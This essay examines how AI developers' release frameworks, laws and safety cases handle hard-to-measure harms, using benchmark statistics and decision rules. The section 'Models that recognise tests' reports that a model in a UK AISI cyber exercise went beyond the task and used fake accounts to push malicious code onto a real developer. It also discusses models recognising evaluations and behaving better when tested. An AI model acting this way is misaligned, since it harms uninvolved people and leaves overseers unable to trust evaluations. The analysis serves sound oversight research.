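The measurability test probably still applies, because OpenAI does not appear to have replaced version 2 of the framework by the time it published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would develop the framework further, but the changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, and the announcement does not mention the five tests. The system card still assesses the same three Tracked Categories. According to the ratings quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both new models reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, and Astra also reached High for AI self-improvement.

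In May 2026, however, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, so the two apply together.

The second document covers persuasion again, now as "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns. OpenAI gives three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than evaluations before release.

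Now that the company has named the risk again, it has to account for it publicly. But the rules still don't define a level of manipulation at which a manager should stop a release. The definition also centres on deliberate campaigns, so it would be hard to apply to a chatbot that weakens its users' judgement without anyone intending it.

### How other developers' rules compare

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy depends less on thresholds than it used to. The 2026 version covers catastrophic dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a model and the automation of research. The company's leaders use a written risk assessment to decide whether to deploy a model, so a catastrophic danger can affect that decision even without a numerical limit.

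The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and also addresses models that might resist human control. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model to the public.

Google DeepMind added manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. It defined the threshold as the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, enough that it could cause severe harm. Both companies had access to much the same research, so the difficulty of measurement cannot have forced OpenAI's decision. But writing a threshold is easier than testing for it, and people could easily disagree about what counts as substantial under Google DeepMind's definition.

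xAI took the opposite approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, where it tied release to particular scores. For malicious use, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. For loss of control, it had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure to contradict what it otherwise treats as true.

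These limits are easy to check, but the second one is a weak safeguard because a model that lied in 49% of the trials would pass. Even with a much stricter limit, the official pass mark would be a poor proxy for loss of control, since a model could answer test questions honestly and still resist its operators in some other way.

| Developer and date of rules | Risks named | What may block a release | A harm without a threshold |
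|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | A High or Critical rating without sufficient safeguards | May become a Research Category, or fall to other company rules |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Catastrophic risks, including weapons, sabotage and automated research | Leaders' refusal to accept the written assessment | Can count if it is catastrophic |
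| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, resistance to control | An inadequate safety case once a model reaches a critical level | Does not trigger the safety case review |
| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use and loss of control | A score above the limit on the chosen test | Has no release criterion |

None of these frameworks clearly allows the employee's worry to block a release. At OpenAI the worry fails the criteria of measurability and speed, while at Anthropic the main obstacle is the scale of the harm. An employee who wants to change the rules would therefore need a different argument at each company.

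A company may have release rules outside its safety framework. After the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even without a score. Anyone checking whether a harm can block a release should read the model's launch procedure as well as the framework.

### What laws and public standards require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a much lower threshold for severity than OpenAI does. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The $200 billion that would count as severe under OpenAI's framework is 200 times that amount.

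The harm must arise from a single incident, though, and must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. If a chatbot contributed to 100 deaths in 100 separate conversations, the law's definition would probably not cover them. Nor would it cover a gradual loss of judgement, however many people it affected.

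Large developers in California must publish a framework, explain how they define and assess their thresholds, and follow the framework. The state does not choose the thresholds, so a company that leaves an unmeasured harm out of its framework can ignore that harm without violating the framework.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a broader rule, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. That version would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have applied that standard without a test score, as courts do when they judge whether a driver was careless. But the bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

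European law could more easily cover the harm the employee is worried about. Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must be significant and able to spread at scale, but the definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

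Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the act. Signatories look for many kinds of systemic risk, but they must always consider four: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament feared a draft had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final code, published in July, made manipulation one of the four.

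For those four, the code asks signatories to define "measurable" risk tiers. For any other systemic risk, signatories may use different criteria if tiers would be unsuitable. So a signatory could use argument and expert opinion to assess users' loss of judgement, provided it first accepted that the risk was systemic. OpenAI's lack of tiers for manipulation is less consistent with the code, because manipulation is one of the four risks that should have them.

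The standard that deals most directly with unmeasured harms is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Measure 1.1, an organisation starts with its most significant risks and documents those that "will not – or cannot – be measured". Under Measure 3.2, it considers ways to track risks that are "difficult to assess using currently available measurement techniques".

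NIST also warns that being unable to measure a risk does not mean that a system "necessarily poses either a high or low risk". A company that followed this advice would record the employee's worry and treat the size of the risk as unknown. It could still release the update, because the documentation requirement does not specify how much weight to give the risk.

### Whether a harm should have to be measurable

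The best argument for OpenAI's condition is that nobody can enforce a threshold without a way to test for it. Suppose a company promised not to release any chatbot that seriously weakened its users' judgement. If a worried employee claimed that every update broke the promise and a product manager claimed that none did, an outsider could not settle the dispute. If the company fixes a score in advance, it cannot so easily change its mind when a launch date approaches.

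A measurable threshold also protects a company from endless objections and lets it concentrate its most expensive work on a few grave dangers. Judging by OpenAI's monitoring costs, that work could quickly become unaffordable if a company had to do it for every danger on a long list.

But OpenAI already relies on judgement once a capability is on the list. The Safety Advisory Group considers all the evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and then whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If that criticism is right, requiring capabilities to be measurable does not make the final decision enforceable. If OpenAI's approach is acceptable, it is hard to see why a release rule should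 not also use judgement for harms that lack a score.

A company could require judgement and a written reason instead of a number. For each plausible harm without a usable test, a named person would record:

- how the harm could happen and what evidence there is
- why the company thinks it acceptable to release the model anyway
- what later observation would change that decision.

Someone outside the product team would need the power to reject the reason and delay the launch. An auditor could then check whether the record existed before the release, who approved it, and whether the company acted if the warning sign appeared. The auditor could not prove that the judgement was right, but a wrong judgement could be traced to the person who approved it.

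For the risks that its legal framework covers, OpenAI already documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. The same practice would suit harms that have no threshold.

Staff under pressure to launch may copy the same written reasons from one release to the next, and a manager who fears blame may choose the reason that is easiest to defend later. If someone reads the reasons, empty ones are easier to spot when each must name a specific observation that would reverse the decision.

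It therefore makes sense to set numerical thresholds only for harms that can be measured, but still consider the others. A company can assess cyberattacks with scores and the loss of judgement with written reasons. The employee's worry could then delay the update without anyone inventing a figure for it.

Such a condition is also weak evidence about ambiguity aversion, because a committee might have written it out of dislike for unknown odds or just to have rules it could enforce. Either way, the condition can lead to neglect even if the managers who later apply it are unbiased. They may be willing to consider an uncertain harm but have no way to do so under the procedure.

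### Questions to put to a framework

A person who wants to know whether a harm can block a release can put these questions to the company's framework:

1. **Does it cover this release?** A rule for new frontier models may exempt an update that changes how an existing model treats its users.
2. **Does it name the harm, and how broadly?** A category for deliberate manipulation may not include a chatbot that causes dependence by accident.
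3. **Must the harm be measurable?** If so, find out whether a possible test is enough or the company needs one that already works.
4. **How is severity counted?** A minimum number of deaths, or a requirement that they occur in a single incident, can exclude small losses to millions of people.
5. **What happens to a harm that fails these conditions?** A promise to study it means more if it comes with a responsible person and a date for the next review.
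6. **What does the company do when a test is inconclusive?** It may apply safeguards until it can rule the danger out, or carry on until someone proves the danger is real.
7. **Who can stop the release, and who can overrule them?** An advisory group that leadership can bypass has less power than one whose approval is necessary.
8. **Can an employee raise a harm that is not on the list?** OpenAI's framework lets staff report possible violations and problems with how the company implements it, but releasing a model with an untracked harm may be neither.
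9. **When can the company relax the rules?** OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, though it must announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's.
10. **Must the company explain why it removed a risk?** The explanation should identify the condition that the risk no longer meets and the evidence for that, so that critics can check it.

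## Judging what a safety case leaves out

If a company's rules allow a harm to block a release, someone has to argue that the harm is unlikely or mild enough to accept. A safety case sets out that argument. Every statement in it may be accurate and a serious harm may still be missing, so readers also have to check what it leaves out.

### A short safety case

Suppose the company with the worried employee writes this safety case for its chatbot update:

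- Top claim: the update is safe for adults to use every day.
- Hazards: the chatbot could encourage self-harm, help someone commit a crime, or reveal private data.
- Argument: the update is safe if tests show that each of these hazards is rare.
- Evidence: an automated judge found no failures in 3,000 test conversations about each hazard.

If the employee's worry about users' judgement proved right, the top claim would be false, but the evidence would still be accurate. This safety case can leave out the worry in three places.

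The top claim covers months of daily use, but the tests covered only single conversations. The company could narrow the claim to "the update rarely encourages self-harm, helps with crime or reveals private data within one conversation". The narrower claim would be less useful to the manager deciding about daily use, but the manager would see how much of the decision has no evidence to support it.

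A test score can also be several steps away from the harm. Yu and colleagues roughly estimated what copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users. The model failed 0.6% of the relevant benchmark trials. They multiplied that rate by four other figures: the share of requests that try to trick the model (about 1%), the chance that a violation leads to legal action (about 0.2%), 3.65 million requests a year, and a typical award of $31,591. The product is about $14,000 a year, which they rounded to $10,000. Only the failure rate came from a safety benchmark, and the 1% was a stand-in, because nobody knew what share of those attempts concerned copyright.

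The second place is the list of hazards. The argument works only if the three hazards are the only important ones, but the company never says so. It should state that claim and defend it, for instance with the record of its coverage audit. Anthropic does something similar in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, where one of the main claims about misaligned models is "Threat modeling is sufficient".

The third is the step from "we found no evidence of harm" to "we have evidence that there is no harm". Whether this step is justified depends on what the test could have detected.

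### What 3,000 clean trials show

If a model fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 3,000 trials, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.0998%. If the company sees no failures in 3,000 trials, it can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

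That result is useful, but a failure rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost 1,000 failures in every million conversations about self-harm. The result also applies only to that harm, under conditions like those in the test. If the test conversations lasted 20 messages and real users talk for weeks, the figure does not cover the later weeks.

The trials must also be independent. If the company wrote 30 prompts and ran each one 100 times, it may have learned little more than it would from 30 trials. In the worst case, the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 9.5%.

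The judge may also miss failures. If it detects a share *d* of them, the limit becomes roughly

3 ÷ (*n* × *d*)

A judge that catches half of all failures doubles the limit to 0.2%. As the share it catches, *d*, approaches zero, the limit grows until it rules out no failure rate. The self-harm test gives no limit for users' loss of judgement, because no conversation in it could have counted as that kind of failure.

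Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, gives the same answer. We can apply it to the earlier estimate of a 1% chance that the update would seriously weaken users' judgement, assuming the update passes a test.

| How well the test detects the harm | Chance that a harmful update passes | Chance that a harmless update passes | Probability of harm after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
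| Well | 20% | 95% | 0.21% |
| Poorly | 90% | 95% | 0.95% |
| Not at all | 95% | 95% | 1% |

In the last row, a harmful update is as likely to pass as a harmless one, so the probability that the update is harmful stays at 1% no matter how many tests of the same kind it passes.

A company should not change its estimate of an untested harm because an update passed its self-harm tests, unless it can explain why a harmless update would be more likely to pass than a harmful one. A pass may be slight evidence about every harm, since a company careful enough to pass those tests is probably careful in other ways. But what helps an update pass can also make it more harmful. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update did well in its tests partly because people liked it, and a chatbot that people like is easier to depend on.

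### Scores that depend on the scorer

So far the calculations have assumed that a failure is easy to recognise. In practice, benchmarks disagree about what counts as one.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, studied five benchmarks that all take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which is a judge model with its instructions and its threshold for calling an answer unsafe. The researchers ran all five scorers on every answer from 13 openly available models. Because the scorers received identical answers, any difference between them on a given set of prompts had to come from the scoring.

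The differences were large. The table gives the results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What it treats as unsafe | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Almost any answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | Specific and convincing help | 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Substantial compliance with a request that breaks policy | 29% |
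| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

A developer could correctly report a rate of 12% or 97% for the same answers, depending on how they were scored. A safety case that gives only the score leaves out much of what readers need to interpret it. For 8 of the 13 models, changing the scorer moved the results more than changing the prompts did, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this pattern suggestive.

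The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank regardless of the scorer, but models in the middle shifted more, and one adapted for finance moved across nine positions. Benchmarks may therefore be good at identifying a very unsafe model but much worse at showing whether an update is slightly safer than the version it replaces, which is often what people deciding on a release want to know.

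Agreement also depended on the harm. On a scale where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated, average agreement was 0.84 for fraud, but 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. Many of the disputed answers were explanations. For example, if someone asks how surveillance cameras could reveal private information, one scorer penalises any substantial answer, while another penalises only usable instructions. The study was exploratory and the models were mostly small. Still, whether a chatbot's advice weakens a person's judgement depends on context at least as much as these harms do, so the first benchmark for it should not be treated as conclusive.

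Human readers could in principle correct the judges' errors, but hiring them is expensive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with more than 6,000 human labels on answers obtained by attacking models' safeguards. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Many attacks had seemed to succeed because a judge wrongly flagged a harmless answer as harmful. Some methods try up to 10,000 variations of a prompt. Over that many attempts, even a judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000 will almost certainly report a success, even if every answer is harmless.

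These errors make models look more dangerous than they are. But the human labellers saw only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, so the comparison cannot show how many harmful answers that judge missed. The selection also made the task harder than everyday moderation. A reader of a safety case needs the judge's error rate on answers like the ones in the test, including a sample of those it passed as safe.

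### An error in a published exposure table

Calculations can also contain errors. Yu and colleagues adjust refusal rates for how often people make each kind of request. In their table for Claude 3 Haiku, two of the four printed results do not follow from their formula. The results below are unrefused requests per 100,000.

| Category | Printed refusal rate | Share of real requests | Printed result | Recalculated from the printed rate | Using the appendix's refusal rate |
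|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,150 | 153 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 120 | 901 | 1,150 |

The figure for violence is impossible, since the model cannot have failed to refuse 1,150 requests when only 790 in 100,000 concern violence or extremism. The paper's appendix gives refusal rates of 84.8% for violence and 80.6% for sexual content, the reverse of the main table, and its results match the formula. The main table evidently swaps the refusal rates and results of the two rows.

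With the swap corrected, sexual content is nearly ten times as common as violence among unrefused requests, whereas the printed table shows the reverse. A developer who relied on the table might have spent its next testing budget on the wrong category. Anyone can find the mistake with a calculator because Yu and colleagues published their inputs, and a safety case should include its inputs too.

The method is still useful. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that the versions of ChatGPT and Claude they tested each gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of cases involving suicide attempts. They nevertheless estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from ChatGPT, mostly because far more teenagers use it.

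### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a software developer to accept malicious code.

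Newer Claude models behaved better when researchers repeated the scenario, but their output also included statements that they were being tested more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. If training explains it, the newer models should also behave better in real use, but the result is little evidence of that if they behaved better because they recognized the test.

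If a model can recognise a test, passing it can even make the model slightly more likely to be harmful. Suppose a harmful model always recognises the test and passes, while a harmless one passes 95% of the time because it sometimes makes an innocent mistake. A pass then raises the probability that the model is harmful from 1% to 1.05%, when the company would have expected a large fall.

Recognition does not fully explain Mythos 5's behavior. The institute's own report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When researchers asked it separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. It could therefore have scored well on a benchmark of ethical questions, and a safety case that cited the score would have relied on a poor proxy.

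### Anthropic's Risk Reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic publishes a longer argument of this kind in its Risk Reports. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version in early December. Under the policy, a Risk Report must explain:

- how the company chose which catastrophic risks to assess
- what evidence it has about each model's abilities and behaviour
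- which safeguards it uses and how well they work
- how much risk remains, for each threat and overall
- why it thinks the benefits justify that risk
- where its practice has departed from what the previous report described.

The company publishes a report every three to six months rather than for each release. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Like OpenAI's framework, this rule would probably not have covered the GPT-4o update.

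Outside review is compulsory only when Anthropic's oversight trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model that can largely automate AI research, by Anthropic's own definition, and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusion. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, with only legally necessary redactions, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the evidence and reasoning, say which claims they dispute, and judge whether the redactions were fair. Since a Risk Report mostly covers models that people are already using, this review will usually come too late to stop a release.

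In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of one part of the August 2026 report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on trust in the safeguards or the alignment training.

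A model too weak to do catastrophic damage unnoticed poses little risk whatever its aims, but this argument loses force as models become more capable. Anthropic allows for this in its policy, where it expects early safety cases to rely heavily on limited abilities and later ones to add evidence about monitoring and behaviour. Jurkovic and colleagues found that evidence weak in Anthropic's report. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If Anthropic would have written much the same report about a somewhat more dangerous model, the report is poor evidence that the risk was low.

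Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed passages, but METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

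METR later got much more access for its work on whether AI is speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the matching section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Both reviews assess the conclusion separately from the argument for it. A company can be right about the risk and still have a poor safety case, and it would be dangerous to reuse the same reasoning for its next model.

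METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's greater access therefore did not mean that the public saw more. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, but outsiders have to trust its reading of evidence that METR says had several plausible interpretations.

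### Recording doubts and confidence

Engineers have a method for keeping objections like these inside the safety case. They call a recorded reason for doubting part of the argument a defeater. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015), in *Eliminative Argumentation*, distinguish doubts about a claim, about the evidence and about the step from one to the other. For the chatbot update, the company might record all three:

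| What the doubt concerns | Recorded doubt | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim that daily use is safe | Regular users may stop making decisions for themselves | A study that follows users for months |
| The evidence from 3,000 conversations | The automated judge may miss subtle encouragement of self-harm | People re-reading a sample of the answers it passed |
| The step from the tests to daily use | Problems may appear only after weeks of conversation | Longer tests, or a narrower top claim |

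Each doubt stays in the document until someone answers it or openly accepts it as unresolved. The employee can add a row for a worry without quantifying it, and the manager who approves the release can't say that nobody raised it.

Anthropic's August report has a comparable list of limitations, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Such a list is most useful when a reader traces each doubt to the claims it would weaken. Anthropic supports its claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of argument: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the details of how it trained the current models, and its assessment of their behaviour. If models recognise tests, that could weaken both the first and the last arguments, because the company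 presumably learned about its earlier models partly through similar tests.

The effect can be large. Suppose the chance of such misalignment is 10% before anyone sees the evidence, and each of the four lines of argument is three times as likely to turn out well for a sound model as for a misaligned one. If all four turn out well and are independent, the chance falls to about 0.14%. If test recognition makes two of them worthless, it falls only to about 1.2%, which is nearly nine times higher. These numbers are invented, but the risk is understated in the same way whenever several pieces of evidence share a weakness and are treated as independent.

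A safety case should also state how confident its writers are in each claim. Anthropic's wording ranges from "somewhat unlikely" to "very unlikely", which is more informative than just saying the model is safe. Some engineers have proposed formulas that combine such judgements into one figure for the whole case, but Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed these proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and showed that they can give implausible results. Counting the doubts a team has answered is no better, because the team can raise the count by adding trivial ones. A short explanation of which doubt matters most, and how the conclusion would change if it proved correct, is probably more useful than a formula or a count.

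### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can record a doubt without anyone acting on it. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss.

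Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case, which was supposed to test that assumption, became a "tickbox" exercise with a conclusion that nobody expected to change. When BAE Systems presented its work as finished, it had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, which was meant to provide independent advice, endorsed the work without examining it properly.

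The 30 years of flying resemble the 3,000 clean trials. They were real evidence that a catastrophic fire was rare, but weak evidence about a combination of leaking fuel and a hot pipe that might take decades to occur. AI developers, who have far fewer years of experience to cite, may be tempted to reason in the same way.

Haddon-Cave recommended calling these documents "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand. He also wanted the people who knew and used the equipment to be more involved in writing them. The new name changes the writer's task from defending a conclusion to describing what could go wrong, though it will not make anyone careful.

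### Whether a safety case exposes its gaps

Supporters of safety cases can accept all this and reply that a missing harm is still easier to spot in an argument than in a table of scores. Anthropic's August report gives this reply some support. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that the company disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and downgraded its own verdict from February. A high score for the classifiers would not have shown whether anyone had switched them on. The disclosure fits the policy's requirement to report departures from earlier practice, so the format probably helped. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also lists an incident in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring. Both facts are embarrassing for a company to publish, and METR could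 criticise the reasoning so precisely only because Anthropic had set it out.

The reply has less force when the claims are vague. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that what AI companies say about losing control of their models is too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wants outside researchers to spend less effort checking companies' arguments and more producing their own evidence, and to publish that evidence as fully as possible. A critic who only checks the steps of a safety case will tend to stay within its list of hazards, while an investigator can start from a question the company may not have asked, such as whether people who use a chatbot every day make fewer decisions.

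The Nimrod case is a stronger objection, because its gaps were on record and the aircraft kept flying. A safety case makes omissions easier to find than a score table does, but only for someone who has time to look, access to the evidence and no stake in the answer. Such a reader can pick a harm that the document does not mention and ask which of its statements would be false if that harm were real. For the chatbot update, a widespread loss of judgement would make the top claim false but leave every hazard claim and test result true, so the safety case gives no reason to think that harm is absent.

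## Weighing a harm that has no number

When a safety case gives no reason to think a harm is absent, the people who approve the release still have to decide how much weight to give that harm. Suppose the company with the worried employee is preparing a larger update, in which the chatbot remembers its users and gives them advice unprompted. The company can release the update to everyone, release it to gradually larger groups of users, or delay it. It has measured some harms, such as wrong answers about medicines, but it has no test for whether the update would seriously weaken users' judgement. Its staff put the chance of that between 0 and 10%, with a best guess of 3%.

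| | Full release | Staged release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Measured harm | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Value before the unmeasured harm | 80 | 60 | 0 |
| Loss if the unmeasured harm occurs | 1,000 | 200 | 0 |

The figures are invented and the units are arbitrary. A staged release loses less because the company expects to notice the harm and stop before most users have the update. If *p* is the probability of the unmeasured harm, the options are worth:

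- full release: 80 − 1,000*p*
- staged release: 60 − 200*p*
- delay: 0.

Full release is better than staged release when *p* is below 2.5%, and worse when *p* is above that. Delay is better than staged release only when *p* is above 30%, far outside the range that the staff think plausible.

### Four decision rules

| Rule | Full release | Staged release | Delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the harm | 80 | 60 | 0 | Full |
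| Expected value, using 3% | 50 | 54 | 0 | Staged |
| Maxmin | −20 | 40 | 0 | Staged |
| Equal weight on the best guess and the worst case | 15 | 47 | 0 | Staged |
| Minimax regret (largest regret, lower is better) | 60 | 20 | 80 | Staged |

**Expected value** multiplies each possible result by its probability and adds the products. It treats harms and benefits alike, and a company that makes many releases with sound probabilities will do best on average by following it. Its weakness here is that the result depends on a 3% probability that the staff could hardly justify over 2%. At 2%, full release would score higher, by 60 to 56.

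**Maxmin** compares the options by their lowest expected value across the whole range of probabilities. For both kinds of release, the lowest value comes at 10%. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) proves that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if comparing worst cases over a set of probabilities. The most important condition is that the person likes to hedge against unknown odds, and the others are standard conditions of consistency. In Ellsberg's unknown urn, for example, a bet on red and a bet on black seem equally good. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between them has exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains, and may prefer that to either bet alone.

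Their theorem does not specify which probabilities belong in the set, and the maxmin choice depends heavily on them. If one alarmed colleague persuaded the others to raise the top of the range from 10% to 31%, a staged release would be worth −2 in the worst case and the company would delay, even if everyone's best guess were still 3%. An older rule with a similar name ignores probabilities and compares the worst outcomes, which are −920, −140 and 0, so it leads to delay whatever the range. Anyone who proposes to "plan for the worst" should therefore explain whether they mean the worst probability in the range or the worst outcome.

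**The weighted version**, which Ellsberg suggested, blends the best guess and the worst case. In this example, staged release is the better choice whatever the weights, because it is ahead on both. In general, though, evidence can't determine the right weight, because the weight expresses how cautious the decision-maker wants to be.

**Minimax regret** compares how far each option could fall short of the best one and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the true probability is 0, staged release is worth 20 less than full release. If it is 10%, full release is worth 60 less than staged release. Unlike maxmin, this rule counts needless delay as a serious mistake, and delay does worst of the three options here.

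However, adding an option that nobody should want can change which release minimax regret selects. Suppose a product manager proposes installing the update on every phone that a partner company sells. This would be worth 130 before counting the unmeasured harm, which would reduce that value by 3,000 if it occurred. At the best guess of a 3% chance of harm, the proposal is worth only 40, less than either existing kind of release. But staged release could now fall short of the best option by as much as 70, and full release by at most 60, so minimax regret selects full release instead.

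In the original example, each rule amounts to acting on a single probability of harm: 0% for ignoring the harm, 3% for expected value, 6.5% for the equal blend and 10% for maxmin. Minimax regret, when it compares full with staged release, is equivalent to using 5%, the middle of the range. Ignoring the harm is the only rule that uses a probability below 2.5%. The people who approve the release therefore only need to judge whether the harm is likelier than 2.5%, and don't have to agree on a rule or an exact figure.

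### Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

Maxmin and the weighted rule add caution purely because the odds are unknown, so the case for using them depends on whether ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds, is reasonable. Experiments like Ellsberg's have often found this preference, but that does not show it is reasonable.

One objection is that Ellsberg's typical player makes choices that no estimate of the urn's contents could justify. The player might answer that unknown odds are simply riskier. Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, shows that for a single yes-or-no bet this is false, at least if risk means variance, the usual measure of how widely results spread. The variance of such a bet depends only on the average probability, μ:

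variance = μ(1 − μ)

For example, if the company knows that the chance of harm is 3%, the variance is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291. If it instead thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0% or 6%, the average variance within the two cases is 0.0282, and the difference between the cases adds 0.0009, which gives the same total of 0.0291.

This is a good reply to anyone who calls one ambiguous bet riskier, but release decisions are rarely so simple. Harms vary in severity, and Whelan notes that for most continuous quantities, doubt about the underlying figures increases variance. A company also releases many updates. If ten of them shared the same unknown probability of harm, equally likely to be 0 or 6%, the variance in the number of harmful updates would be 0.372, compared with 0.291 for a known 3%. The doubt would add risk because the company would be wrong about all ten together.

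Whelan quotes Ellsberg as writing that people who preferred the known odds both times did so "deliberately, without apology", because it seemed sensible to them. Whelan suspects that some of them were misjudging the variance, which would make their choice an understandable error.

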